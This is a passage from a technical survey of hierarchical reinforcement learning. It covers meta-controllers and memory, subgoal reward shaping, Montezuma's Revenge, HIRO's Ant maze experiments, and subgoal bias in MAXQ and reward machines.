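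Steckelmacher, Roijers and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs with Memoryless Options and Option-Observation Initiation Sets*, had already proved a similar result for options. In their counterexample, which is even smaller than the corridor, the agent must produce the sequence A, B, A, B and so on while its observation never changes. They solve this by restricting which options may follow which. In the corridor, a designer could give the agent two copies of "go to $s_6$" and allow it to leave only after the second. The name of the option it has just finished then serves as its memory. The designer can also keep the count of visits outside the agent, in a small automaton called a reward machine.

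The corridor proof assumes that the meta-controller always picks the same goal in the same state. A memoryless meta-controller that picks at random can do much better than 0.01. Suppose that in $s_6$ it chooses $s_5$ with probability $p$ and the exit otherwise. The agent can leave on any of its first six visits and still get out within 20 moves, and only leaving on the first visit forfeits the full reward. Its chance of earning that reward is therefore

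$$p - p^6$$

which reaches about 0.58 when $p$ is 0.7.

### Results with a perfect controller

The experiments used a ready-made controller that always takes the shortest path to its goal, or the likeliest actions where moves can fail. Only the meta-controllers learned, so any difference in the scores comes from how they chose goals. There were three of them. One was the h-DQN meta-controller. Another, h-REINFORCE, used a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the probability of each choice directly according to the return that followed it. The last, Rh-REINFORCE, was the same except for a recurrent layer. Average rewards over ten runs were as follows:

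| Environment | h-DQN | h-REINFORCE | Rh-REINFORCE (recurrent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain corridor | 0.116 | 0.013 | optimal after 2,000 episodes |
| Stochastic corridor | 0.054 | 0.071 | 0.416 |
| Doom corridor | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.835 |
| Grid | not solved | not solved | optimal after 14,000 episodes |

The memoryless scores for the plain corridor were measured after 10,000 episodes. The Doom corridor is the same task inside a video game, where the agent receives camera images instead of a state number. In the grid, the agent must visit three landmarks in turn, return to its starting cell after each one, and then leave. It therefore needs four different goals in the starting cell alone. Neither memoryless system found an optimal policy in 20,000 episodes.

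An average of 0.116 in the plain corridor means h-DQN earned the full reward in about 11% of episodes, which a fixed rule could never do. According to the paper, the agent was still choosing some goals at random during training and occasionally got the right sequence by luck. Near-ties between goals probably helped. If the agent usually leaves $s_6$ for 0.01, leaving is worth 0.01 and stepping back first is worth almost as much, so a small update to the network can change the preferred goal between visits.

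In the Doom corridor, h-DQN did worse than an agent that walks straight out. Since every exit gives a reward of at least 0.01, its average of 0.006 means that at least 40% of episodes ran out of time.

The theorem doesn't explain all of the low scores. h-REINFORCE chooses goals at random with learned probabilities, so it could have learned the 70% rule and averaged about 0.58. It scored 0.013, which suggests it learned to leave early instead.

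The stochastic corridor is a weaker test of the theorem than it looks. Moving right fails half the time, as in the original six-state task. By the gambler's-ruin formula, an agent that keeps trying to go right reaches $s_6$ from $s_3$ with probability 3/6, and after stepping back to $s_5$ it returns with probability 5/6. Its chance of two visits is therefore 5/12, for an average reward of 0.4225. In the experiment, a handcrafted optimal policy scored 0.423 and a random one 0.031. It is surprising that the optimal policy's score matches the calculation, which assumes no time limit. A strict limit of 20 moves would have reduced the best possible score to about 0.27, so the limit may have counted something other than moves.

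Without a tight limit, the agent doesn't need memory here. A meta-controller that alternates between $s_6$ and $s_5$ forever also gets 0.4225, since the agent eventually slips all the way back to the exit. h-DQN scored 0.054, so it failed to learn a policy that it could have represented. It was probably misled in the same way as the flat Q-learner in the six-state corridor, because a single estimate for leaving $s_6$ has to cover both first and later visits.

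The controller can reach every goal it is given while the agent fails the task. In the plain corridor, a meta-controller that shuttles the agent between $s_5$ and $s_6$ sets 18 goals in 20 moves, and the controller reaches all of them. With h-DQN's usual bonus, the controller would collect 18 points, but the task reward is zero. Improving the controller or its bonus would not help.

The paper doesn't claim that a recurrent meta-controller can solve every task, or that it beats other deep learning systems. It also acknowledges that an agent without a hierarchy might do well. A comparison with a flat agent that has a recurrent network would have shown whether the corridor needs anything besides memory.

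### Robots that have to count

Robots have the same problem when they must repeat an action a set number of times. In *MemER*, Sridhar, Pan and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm put exact numbers of scoops of peanuts and jelly beans into two bowls. An upper-level model chose short instructions and a lower-level policy carried them out. The lower-level policy stayed the same while the upper level's memory varied. Over 20 trials, the total error was 61 scoops with only the current image, 26 with the last 8 images, 12 with the last 32, and 1 with a few images selected from the whole episode. A person choosing the instructions made no errors.

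*MemJev* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also kept the lower level fixed, and gave the upper level a recurrent memory of what the camera had recorded. The robot succeeded in 67.0% of episodes on four counting tasks. Clearing the memory before each decision, so that only the last eight images remained, cut this to 16.0%. That comparison exaggerates the benefit of memory, because the model had learned to depend on it. A version trained without memory succeeded in 41.5% of episodes. Even with correct subgoals from the simulator, the robot succeeded only 79% of the time, so the lower level caused many of the remaining failures.

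In both robot systems, the upper level learned from demonstrations with labelled subgoals. The results show that memory helps in choosing goals, but not that a meta-controller could learn to use memory from a rare task reward, as the one in the two-visit corridor did.

### Sixty states and nineteen subgoals

Subgoals can also cause trouble in a corridor where the agent needs to know only its position. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) uses a chain of 60 states with the start at one end and the goal at the other. Every move succeeds. The agent is a flat Q-learner with a discount factor of 0.95.

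Their goal-only reward is +1 at the goal and −1 in every other state. To add subgoals, they changed the −1 in every third state to −0.7, which gives 19 equal bonuses of 0.3. They also tried a rising profile, in which the values of the same 19 subgoals increase toward the goal. They computed these values with a linear program (a standard method for optimizing under constraints).

The agent learned much faster with the rising profile than with equal subgoals, as measured by how often its preferred action was the right one. With equal subgoals, it learned even more slowly than with the goal-only reward.

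To explain such differences, Sowerby and colleagues define the subjective discount of a reward function. It is the lowest discount factor, counting down from the real one, at which the reward still makes the desired behaviour best. They also require the best action in every state to beat the alternative by at least 0.01. A low subjective discount means that an agent could choose correctly without looking far ahead. Since a discount factor of $\gamma$ corresponds to a horizon of roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, the values can be read as distances:

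| Reward | Subjective discount | Approximate horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Equal subgoals | 0.951 | 20 steps |
| Goal only | 0.924 | 13 steps |
| Rising subgoals | 0.823 | 6 steps |
| A computed reward in every state | 0.213 | 1 step |

The subjective discount is only a rough guide to learning speed. In a separate grid world, learning was fastest with rewards that had an intermediate subjective discount, not the lowest. Rewarding every state doesn't guarantee fast learning either. On the chain, a different reward that also covered every state led to much slower learning because it was chosen to give good and bad actions nearly equal values.

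### Why equal bonuses slowed learning

The agent gets the −0.7 every time it enters a subgoal. It enters one every three steps when walking toward the goal, but can enter the same one every two steps by moving back and forth next to it. Moving back and forth therefore collects bonuses faster, and the only reason to move on is the goal itself, which is far away and heavily discounted.

Suppose the agent is at the first subgoal, 57 steps from the goal. Arriving at the goal pays 1, while staying in the chain forever costs 20 in discounted penalties, so arrival is worth 21 more than staying. Discounted back to the first subgoal, that is $21 \times 0.95^{56} = 1.19$. Adding the bonuses gives the value of each plan, relative to a penalty of 1 at every step:

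$$\text{walk on:}\quad 1.19 + 0.3\,(\gamma^2 + \gamma^5 + \dots + \gamma^{53}) = 2.97$$

$$\text{loiter:}\quad 0.3\,(\gamma + \gamma^3 + \gamma^5 + \dots) = 2.92$$

Walking on is only slightly better. A single step in the wrong direction lowers the return by even less, about 0.004, because the agent can turn round immediately. With the goal-only reward, the smallest such difference in the chain is about 0.051. The agent's estimates at the first subgoal are around −17, and with equal subgoals they must be accurate to a few thousandths before the agent reliably prefers the right direction.

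If the bonus were above about 0.31, loitering at the first subgoal would be the better plan, and a perfectly trained agent would never reach the goal. This limit depends on how far apart the subgoals are. With a subgoal every ten states, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.20, because an agent walking on would pass subgoals less often. With one every two states, the limit rises to about 2, because an agent collects bonuses equally fast whether it walks or loiters.

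With a rising profile, reaching the next subgoal is worth more than going back to the last one, so the agent can find the right direction by looking a few steps ahead instead of 57. However, computing the profile with the linear program requires the desired policy and the effect of every action, and someone who knew all that wouldn't need the agent to learn the task. The practical lesson is therefore the general shape of the reward, which rises from one subgoal to the next.

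### Rising tiers and one-time bonuses

Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, turned that shape into a rule that doesn't require knowing how actions work. The designer sorts states into tiers, from worst to best, and gives every state in tier $i$ the same reward $r_i$. No reward is above zero, and

$$r_i < \frac{r_{i+1}}{1-\gamma}$$

A single step in one tier then carries a larger penalty than staying forever in the next tier up, so the agent gains nothing by lingering or dropping back. The resulting policy is provably Pareto-optimal: no other policy can do better at reaching the goal early or at avoiding bad states without doing worse at the other. In a 90-state chain where one move in five goes the wrong way, a Q-learner generally reached the goal sooner when there were more tiers.

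The drawback is that the rewards grow very quickly. At a discount factor of 0.95, each tier's penalty has to be more than 20 times that of the tier above. If each of the 19 subgoals in the 60-state chain started a new tier, the largest penalty would have to be more than $10^{24}$ times the smallest. Zhou and colleagues met a milder version of this problem when training a neural network to navigate a grid of four rooms. Five tiers worked best, and adding more slowed learning. They attribute this to rescaling all rewards to between −1 and 0, which left the upper tiers almost indistinguishable.

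Equal bonuses are much less of a problem if the agent can collect each one only once. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021) analyses this case for tasks where moves never fail, using value iteration, which updates the estimates for all states at once in repeated sweeps. If every route passes through the same subgoals in the same order, the number of sweeps needed depends on the longest gap between subgoals, not the whole distance to the goal. The number fell from 8 to 3 in the paper's small example maze. In the 60-state chain, one-time bonuses every three states would reduce it from 59 to 3. If different routes pass through different subgoals, the agent may still reach the goal quickly in training but settle on a longer path.

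For this to work, the agent's state has to include which bonuses it has already collected. Otherwise, two situations with different futures look the same to it, as in the two-visit corridor. In Pac-Man the screen shows this, because a pellet disappears when the player eats it. Zhai and colleagues trained a Q-learner on a small version of the game where winning paid 10. After 1,000 episodes, it won 0.6% of games when trained with no pellet bonus, 78.0% with a bonus of 1 and 93.6% with a bonus of 10. By 2,500 episodes all three versions won at least 96%, so the bonuses mainly saved training time. When they added a point for every step survived to the 1-point pellet bonus, the agent could collect the survival points indefinitely, and it won only 12.9% of games even after 2,500 episodes.

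One-time bonuses also help with much larger models. *StructRL* (Yin, Woo and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot model on simulated kitchen tasks such as packing a lunch box. Each subtask earned a bonus at most once, and only after the steps that must come before it, so closing an empty box earned nothing. The bonus was larger when the robot finished the subtask quickly compared with human demonstrations. The robot completed 49.1% of tasks, against 41.5% for the best competing method that learned by trial and error. Most of the gain came from the subtask bonuses, and the ordering and speed adjustment contributed less.

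### Delays and starting estimates

The timing of a bonus also matters. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) trained agents to cross a grid where they had to block lasers for one another. They added a bonus for each crossing and delayed it by zero to four steps. The number of rewards stayed the same, but the agents learned better policies when the bonus came sooner. This is one more reason not to judge a task's difficulty by how many of its steps carry a reward.

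The effect of a bonus also depends on the agent's estimates before training. When every estimate starts at the same value $Q_0$, the first Q-learning update raises an action's estimate only if its reward is greater than $(1-\gamma)Q_0$. Müller and Kudenko (2025) demonstrated this in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* on a 25 × 25 grid, using shaping rewards computed from the true value of every state. An agent whose estimates started at zero soon learned to reach the goal, but agents that started at 1 or −1 still hadn't converged after 100,000 steps.

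In the 60-state chain, if the estimates start at zero, even a subgoal fails this test because its reward, −0.7, is negative. The first time the agent enters one, the estimate for that move falls, and the agent tries the other direction next.

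## Montezuma's Revenge and robot mazes: is it the hierarchy or the bonus?

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which an explorer moves through a series of rooms collecting treasure. The first room has two locked doors, in the top corners, and a key on the left. To get the key, the explorer must climb down a ladder in the middle and another at the lower right, cross the floor past a moving skull, and climb up a third ladder at the lower left. The key gives 100 points. The explorer must then go back and open a door, which gives another 300. Touching the skull or falling off a platform kills the explorer.

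A flat DQN scores 0 in Montezuma's Revenge. According to Lintunen and Machado's *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), the key is about 70 decisions away. If half of the joystick's 18 actions were acceptable at each decision, a random player would get the key about once in $10^{21}$ attempts. The true odds are better because a wasted move does no harm in many places. But random exploration does badly at tasks like this one, where the route is long and mistakes can be fatal. The best deep learning system that Kulkarni and colleagues could cite in 2016, a DQN trained on many machines, averaged 4.16 points, or about one key every 24 games.

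### A list of objects as goals

Kulkarni and colleagues wrote an object detector for the game to find the ladders, doors and key that served as goals. Both levels were neural networks that received the last four frames. The controller also received an image that was blank except for a mark at the goal's location.

For about the first 2.3 million steps, the meta-controller chose goals at random while the controller practised reaching them. Both levels then trained together for another 2 million steps. By the end, the agent scored about 400 points per episode, the most the first room offers. It learned to reach the easier goals first, such as the middle ladder and the right-hand door, and later the key and the lower ladders. In one sample run, the meta-controller chose the key first, and the explorer ran into the skull. The meta-controller then chose the lower-right ladder, the key and the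 door, and the controller reached all three.

The list of objects helped the agent a lot. Three ladders and the key divide the 70 decisions into four stretches of about 17. With the same even odds at each decision, a random controller would complete one stretch about once in 130,000 attempts, and would get a bonus each time. The agent also didn't have to work out which parts of the screen mattered, though it still had to learn in what order to visit the objects and that only the key and the doors give points.

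*LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the first room of Montezuma's Revenge as a test, with a controller network taken from h-DQN. It describes the room with only five true-or-false facts: whether the explorer is at each of the three ladders, whether it is at the right-hand door, and whether it has the key.

The DQN that scored 0 had no object detector, no goal bonus and no hierarchy. As in the corridor, the comparison can't show which of these made the difference.

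### The same bonus without the hierarchy

Dilokthanakul, Pawlowski and colleagues (2017), in *Feature Control as Intrinsic Motivation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, used goals that require no knowledge of the game. The meta-controller picks a goal every 100 steps. In one version of the agent, the goal is to change the pixels in one of 36 square patches of the screen. In the other, it is to change the values in one of 32 feature maps, which are grids of numbers that the agent's own network computes from the screen. At each step, the lower level gets a bonus of 0.05 times the chosen patch's or map's share of the total change.

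Unlike h-DQN's controller, the lower level here also receives task reward. Its total reward is

$$r = \beta\, r_{\text{task}} + (1-\beta)\, r_{\text{bonus}}$$

Dilokthanakul and colleagues tried five values of $\beta$ on four games. The agents did very badly with $\beta = 0$, when the lower level received only the bonus, and about as well as an ordinary flat agent with $\beta = 1$, when the lower level received only task reward. The best value in all four games was 0.75.

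At that setting, picking up the key is worth 0.75 to the lower level, because the program caps each task reward at 1. The bonus is worth at most $0.25 \times 0.05 = 0.0125$ per step, or 1.25 over 100 steps, and reaches that maximum only if nothing outside the chosen patch moves. The average across the 36 patches is about 0.035 per 100 steps, so the key is usually worth much more than the bonus. In one recorded game, the explorer went to the ladder the meta-controller selected. When the meta-controller then selected a different patch, the lower level steered the explorer toward the key instead.

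Dilokthanakul and colleagues at first attributed part of the improvement to the meta-controller directing exploration over long periods. In a November 2017 update to the paper, they reported that a flat agent trained on the same mixture of rewards had done as well in Montezuma's Revenge, and that the meta-controller's decisions didn't seem to contribute much. They now attributed the improvement mainly to useful features that the network learned from the bonus.

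The corridor experiment lacked this comparison, which here suggests that the bonus matters more than the hierarchy. But the comparison doesn't show that h-DQN could do without its meta-controller. The feature-control agent's lower level received task reward, so it could learn to get the key by itself. h-DQN's controller was rewarded for getting the key only when the meta-controller chose it as the goal. Removing that hierarchy would mean adding the object bonuses to the task reward, and a flat agent rewarded for reaching ladders can get stuck on one.

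### Goals the agent finds for itself

Rafati and Noelle (2018), in *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, kept h-DQN's two levels but had the program find the goals. It searches the agent's stored experience for unusual events, such as a large reward or a sudden change of screen, and uses the places where they happened as goals. It also clusters the rest of the experience by similarity and uses each cluster's centre as a goal.

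In Montezuma's Revenge, the program searched for goals every 100,000 steps, using ten clusters. It found the key, the doors, ladders, platforms and a rope. Removing overlaps left 11 goals. The controller trained alone for 2.5 million steps, then both levels trained together for about 2 million more, after which the agent regularly scored 400. h-DQN had reached the same score with almost the same amount of training, but it used a custom-built object detector.

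Rafati and Noelle's method still needed help at the start. The first goals came from an edge-detection program, on the assumption that edges in a picture usually belong to objects. The search for unusual events can't identify the key as a source of reward until the explorer has picked it up, which it first did through practice at reaching the edge-based goals.

They also compared their agent with a flat one in a simpler task, a grid of four rooms where the agent gets 10 points for reaching a key and 40 for then reaching a lock. The flat agent learned to go to the key but then stayed near it, while the hierarchical agent eventually succeeded in every episode. However, the agents' input didn't include whether they had the key. As in the six-state corridor, missing information like this hurts a flat agent much more than a meta-controller, so the flat agent might have done much better if its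 input had included it.

### How the game stands now

These scores are now of historical interest. The 400 points come from a single room, and current agents reach later rooms without being given a list of objects.

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) reported the best results, by a wide margin, among methods that use no game-specific knowledge. Its program explores without training an agent on a bonus. It runs a group of copies of the game, each making random moves for a few steps at a time. When the explorer dies in one copy, the program replaces that copy with a duplicate of the one with the most points, breaking ties by choosing the one with the least familiar screen. After the search finds a high-scoring run, a second program trains an agent on it, starting near the end of the run and gradually moving the starting point back. The search needed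 about a tenth as much play as standard novelty bonuses do, but it has to restore saved states of the game, which is easy in a simulator and often impractical with a physical robot.

Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, plays a single copy of the game from start to finish. It learns features of the screen that change slowly during play, which tend to separate regions with few connections between them. For each feature it trains two options, one rewarded for increasing the feature's value and one for decreasing it. The top level learns from task reward when to use an option and when to take a single action. On a set of ten especially difficult Atari games, Wayfarer has the best overall results of any agent that learns from one copy of the game. In Montezuma's Revenge it beat all three agents in the comparison, although a human player still did at least as well. Some options it learned in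 the first room also worked in rooms it had never visited, where they took the explorer down ladders and past skulls.

Many agents trained on novelty bonuses still score nothing in Montezuma's Revenge. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) introduced a bonus for improving the agent's predictions, and an agent trained with it began to do reasonably well within 20 million steps. An older bonus, based on the size of the prediction error, took 50 million. h-DQN learned the first room in 4.3 million steps. Comparing these figures gives a rough idea of how much its list of objects helped, though the experiments differed in other ways too.

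### Subgoals as positions

In robot tasks, the subgoals are usually positions instead of objects. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a two-level agent called HIRO and tested it on a simulated four-legged robot called the Ant. At fixed intervals, the upper level sets a subgoal $g$, which is a desired change in the robot's position and posture. After each action, the lower level receives a reward equal to minus its remaining distance from the target:

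$$r = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert$$

For example, a robot at position 2 with a subgoal of +3 has a target of 5. If it then moves to 2.5, its reward is −2.5 and its subgoal becomes +2.5, which keeps the target at 5.

Unlike h-DQN's all-or-nothing bonus, a distance reward gives the lower level something to learn from after every action, even if it falls far short of the target, which is why this kind of reward remains popular. *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Elashaal, Hfaiedh and colleagues, 2026) uses it for search-and-rescue tasks. But the formula measures distance in a straight line. If the target is on the other side of a wall, the lower level may get its best reward by pressing against the wall, so the upper level has to learn to choose subgoals that lead around it.

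In the first of three navigation tasks, Ant Maze, the robot walks to the end of a U-shaped corridor. In Ant Push, a movable block stands between the robot and its target, and the robot has to walk around to the left and push the block aside. In Ant Fall, it has to push a block into a chasm and cross over it. The robot earns more as it approaches the target, so the task reward in these mazes isn't sparse. But a robot that walks straight toward the target in Ant Push shoves the block into its own path.

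After 10 million steps, HIRO's success rates were 99% in Ant Maze, 92% in Ant Push and 66% in Ant Fall, averaged over ten runs. A flat version of HIRO made almost no progress. Another flat agent, VIME, which gets a bonus for gaining information about its environment, succeeded 2% of the time in Ant Push and never in the other two. This suggests that not every bonus is enough to solve these tasks, although VIME also uses a different learning algorithm.

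### Relabelling old subgoals

Like h-DQN's meta-controller, HIRO's upper level learns from stored experience that goes out of date as the lower level improves. Suppose the upper level set a goal of three metres east, and the lower level, still untrained, moved one metre north. The record attributes whatever task reward followed to the goal of three metres east.

HIRO keeps such records but changes the subgoal in them. For each one, it looks for the subgoal that would make the current lower level most likely to repeat the old actions. In practice it chooses the candidate $\tilde g$ with the smallest value of

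$$\sum_i \lVert a_i - \mu(s_i, \tilde g_i) \rVert^2$$

where $a_i$ is an action in the record and $\mu(s_i, \tilde g_i)$ is what the current lower level would do in the same state with the new subgoal. There are ten candidates: the original subgoal, the movement that the robot actually made, and eight random variations on that movement. In the example, the new label would probably be close to "one metre north". The upper level can then learn what going north is worth.

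Without relabelling, the agent still learned quite well in the easier tasks, but relabelling helped considerably in Ant Push and Ant Fall. Nachum and colleagues also trained the lower level alone for 2 million steps and then froze it, so that records couldn't go out of date. This worked better than HIRO in a simple task where the robot gathers apples and avoids bombs, but worse in the harder mazes, probably because the robot needed skills there that it hadn't practised. h-DQN also trained its controller first, but kept training it afterwards.

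Another approach is to relabel each record with the result that the agent actually achieved. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared this approach with HIRO's relabelling on a U-shaped Ant Maze. Agents using either method learned faster than an agent without relabelling, and HIRO's method did better.

### Taking the hierarchy apart

HIRO's upper level makes decisions less often than a flat agent, and it chooses positions instead of joint movements. Either difference could help the agent explore or make it easier to learn from past experience. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested these explanations separately on Ant Maze, Ant Push and two tasks in which the robot pushes a small block to a target, AntBlock and AntBlockMaze. Each agent trained for 10 million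 steps, with five runs per setting.

They began by varying how long each subgoal lasted. HIRO normally keeps a subgoal for ten steps, both when acting and when learning from stored experience, and they changed one of these two lengths at a time. For learning, the length made little difference as long as it was more than one step. For acting, longer subgoals tended to help in every task except Ant Maze. But even an agent that chose a new subgoal at every step made some progress, while a flat agent made hardly any.

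Their next experiment tested whether the hierarchy made learning easier. They trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO, taking 30% of its training data from HIRO's experience and the rest from its own. If choosing positions made the task easier to learn, the shadow agent should have lagged behind. When each update added up the task reward over three steps instead of using one, the shadow agent matched HIRO in three tasks and did slightly worse in Ant Maze. A flat agent with the same three-step updates but without HIRO's data still failed.

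The shadow agent relied on a hierarchical agent to do its exploring, so Nachum and colleagues also built two agents that explored without one:

- Explore & Exploit trains one policy on task reward and another to reach random positions. At regular intervals the program picks which of them will control the robot, choosing the explorer 20% of the time. Both learn from all the experience.
- Switching Ensemble trains five policies on task reward and switches between them at random. It has no subgoals and no goal bonus.

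Explore & Exploit matched the hierarchical agents on every task except AntBlockMaze, and Switching Ensemble matched them on every task except Ant Push. Both methods usually did better when each policy stayed in control for several steps.

Sticking with a behaviour helps because it takes the robot farther. A robot that steps left or right at random will typically be about 10 steps from its starting point after 100 steps. If it picks a new random direction only every ten steps, it will typically be about 32 steps away. Switching between trained policies has a similar effect, and the robot also walks competently instead of twitching its joints at random.

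Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the hierarchy's benefit in these tasks came from better exploration. They found no benefit from learning in terms of positions, and a flat agent could get the only benefit of longer time steps by adding up rewards over several steps. They cite Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), who had also found exploration to be a key benefit of options in small grid worlds.

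Explore & Exploit is the more informative of the two on the question of hierarchy or bonus. It keeps a goal bonus but has no upper level that chooses where the explorer goes. Only the explorer, which is separate from the policy that learns the task, receives the bonus, so the bonus helps to collect experience without changing the task policy's return.

Switching Ensemble worked without a hierarchy or a bonus, but its success may depend on the kind of task. The robot's task reward rises as it gets closer to the target, so all five policies can learn from it immediately. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, all five would receive zero reward and have nothing to learn from until one reached the key.

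### Objections and later evidence

Nachum and colleagues acknowledge that other hierarchies, or tasks with sparser rewards, might give different results. They also didn't test whether a hierarchy helps an agent transfer skills to a new task. Wayfarer's options seem to transfer, since some worked in unfamiliar rooms without further training.

The flat agents that Nachum and colleagues tested each combined several policies. When the researchers merged the separate networks into one, both HIRO and the flat agents performed worse. A two-level agent's advantage may therefore come partly from learning different things in separate networks, which its design already requires.

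The most direct evidence against Nachum and colleagues' conclusion comes from Wayfarer. Lintunen and Machado compared the full agent with a version that used options only for exploration and never learned how much task reward each one led to. If exploration were the whole benefit, the two should have done equally well. The restricted version was competitive in the games that are hardest to explore but did worse overall. However, the two versions also explored differently. The restricted version used $\epsilon$-greedy exploration, while the full agent added learned noise to its estimates. The restricted version performed similarly to a third version that used $\epsilon$-greedy but did learn the value of options. Much of the gap may therefore have come from the method of exploration, which is closer to what Nachum and colleagues found.

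Having options did raise Wayfarer's scores. After 100 million frames, its median score across the ten games was 2.5 times that of a version without options, and its mean was 1.2 times as high.

Mhammedi and Cohan's search also supports the exploration argument. It has no upper level and does not train a policy on a bonus while exploring, yet it too solved Ant Maze, with a sparse reward and only camera images as input. In this task at least, an agent could learn without a hierarchy once the search had found a successful route.

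### Subgoals with unpredictable results

A hierarchy can also do harm if the upper level picks subgoals that the lower level can't reach. An existing method called HRAC limits the upper level to subgoals that are reachable within a certain number of steps. Srivastava and Jerath (2026), in *S3*, argue that this isn't enough, because a robot may reach a subgoal on one attempt and miss it on the next. In their example, a robot might squeeze through a narrow doorway but is much more likely to reach a nearby junction in the hallway. Their method, also called S3, encourages the upper level to choose the junction.

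S3 trains a network to predict where the robot might be ten steps after receiving a given subgoal. The more these predictions vary, the lower the score of that choice:

$$\Phi = -\beta \times \text{(total variance of the predicted positions)}$$

Unlike h-DQN's meta-controller, the upper level then gets a bonus equal to the change in this score, added to the task reward. Srivastava and Jerath rely on potential-based shaping to keep the bonus from changing which policy is best. Their printed algorithm omits the discount factor that this requires, so the guarantee would hold only approximately.

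They compared S3 with HIRO and HRAC, training each for 5 million steps in five runs. The table shows the average success rates, along with HIRO's original results from 2018:

| Task | S3 | HRAC | HIRO | HIRO in 2018, 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Maze | 0.827 | 0.832 | 0.790 | 0.99 |
| Ant Push | 0.186 | 0.180 | 0.134 | 0.92 |
| Ant Fall | 0.374 | 0.000 | 0.059 | 0.66 |

S3 did much better than the other methods in Ant Fall, where a badly placed block can ruin the attempt. It made no real difference in Ant Maze, where the robot can undo anything it does. The Ant Push averages are too uncertain to rank the methods. HRAC's average there is 0.180 with a standard error of 0.180. With five runs, that is only possible if one run succeeded about 90% of the time and the other four never succeeded. By the same reasoning, HIRO's 0.059 in Ant Fall came from a single run.

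The Ant Fall result also suggests that exploration isn't the only thing that matters in choosing subgoals. S3 makes the upper level more cautious, which helped in a task where mistakes are permanent, but it may only have helped the agent learn sooner. HIRO's original success rate in Ant Fall was 66%, well above S3's 37%, after twice as much training and counting the best policy found along the way.

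## Two doors and two coffee machines: reaching a subgoal in a way that hurts the task

A controller that reaches its subgoal every time can still harm the task. A subgoal such as "leave the room" or "get coffee" can cover several states, and a controller that gets its bonus on arrival will head for the nearest one, even if another would leave the agent better placed for the rest of the task. The meta-controller can't correct this, because it chooses only the subgoal. The problem couldn't occur in the corridors, because each subgoal there was a single state with one route to it.

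### Two doors

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, Dietterich describes a robot that starts in the left of two rooms and must reach a goal in the right one. Two doors connect the rooms, and each move gives a reward of -1. The programmer splits the task into two subtasks. "Exit" ends when the robot leaves the first room by either door, and "GotoGoal" ends when it reaches the goal. Each subtask can also have a pseudo-reward, a number added when the subtask ends to mark how desirable that ending is. For Exit, the pseudo-reward is 0 at both doors.

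The robot therefore leaves by the nearer door. But the goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one. If the lower door is one move closer to the robot, taking it saves one move in the first room and adds four in the second. The lower door shortens the whole trip only when it is more than four moves closer, but the robot takes it whenever it is closer.

Dietterich uses this example to separate two standards:

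- A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the most task reward of all the policies that the hierarchy allows.
- A policy is recursively optimal if each subtask is solved as well as possible by its own measure, given how the subtasks below it behave.

The robot's policy is recursively optimal, since neither room's subtask could score higher. It is not hierarchically optimal, because the hierarchy also allows a better policy that always uses the upper door. Even a hierarchically optimal policy can be worse than the best policy overall if the hierarchy rules that one out, for example by forbidding some actions within a subtask.

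Dietterich's learning algorithm provably converges to a recursively optimal policy. He deliberately chose this weaker standard because it lets the agent learn each subtask without knowing what comes before or after. In another of the paper's examples, a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination, and one "navigate to this location" subtask serves both trips. If the best way to arrive depended on what the taxi did next, the agent would need to learn two versions of the subtask. The bias doesn't arise here because each location is a single square, so the subtask has only one possible ending. Earlier researchers had also concentrated on subtasks like this, which Dietterich thinks is why they hadn't noticed the problem.

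If a subtask's endings are badly defined, the robot may never reach the goal, which is worse than taking a detour. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the second room's subtask ends when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves by a door. From most squares, a door is closer than the goal. The robot then leaves the right-hand room, leaves the left-hand room, and so on forever, completing a subtask each time. To prevent this, Dietterich usually gives every unwanted ending a large penalty, such as −100.

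### The office and its reward machine

The best-known version of the problem involves coffee and comes from work on reward machines, the automata that could count visits in the two-visit corridor. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced them. A reward machine divides a task into a few stages. At each step it takes in the events that have just occurred, moves to the next stage if one of them triggers the move, and outputs a reward.

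In their office world, the agent walks around a grid containing coffee machines, a mail room, an office and some decorations that break if the agent steps on them. The reward machine for delivering coffee works as follows:

| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Reaches a coffee machine | Has coffee | 0 |
| Has coffee | Reaches the office | Finished | 1 |
| Either | Steps on a decoration | Finished | 0 |

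The agent's input includes the current stage as well as its position, so it doesn't have the memory problem of the two-visit corridor.

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, added a hierarchical method that takes its subgoals from the reward machine automatically. It learns one option for each useful change of stage, such as getting coffee or going to the office. While an option runs, its reward at each step is

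$$r_{\text{option}} = r_{\text{task}} + \begin{cases} r^+ & \text{if the intended change of stage occurs} \\ r^- & \text{if a different change occurs} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the office experiments, $r^+$ was 1 and $r^-$ was 0. The upper level chooses among the options and learns from task reward alone.

Unlike h-DQN's controller, the option receives task reward as well as its bonus. The task reward makes no difference to the coffee option, because the option ends when the agent picks up the coffee, before the reward for delivery. The option gets its bonus of 1 at any coffee machine, and discounting makes an earlier bonus worth more, so the agent goes to the nearest one.

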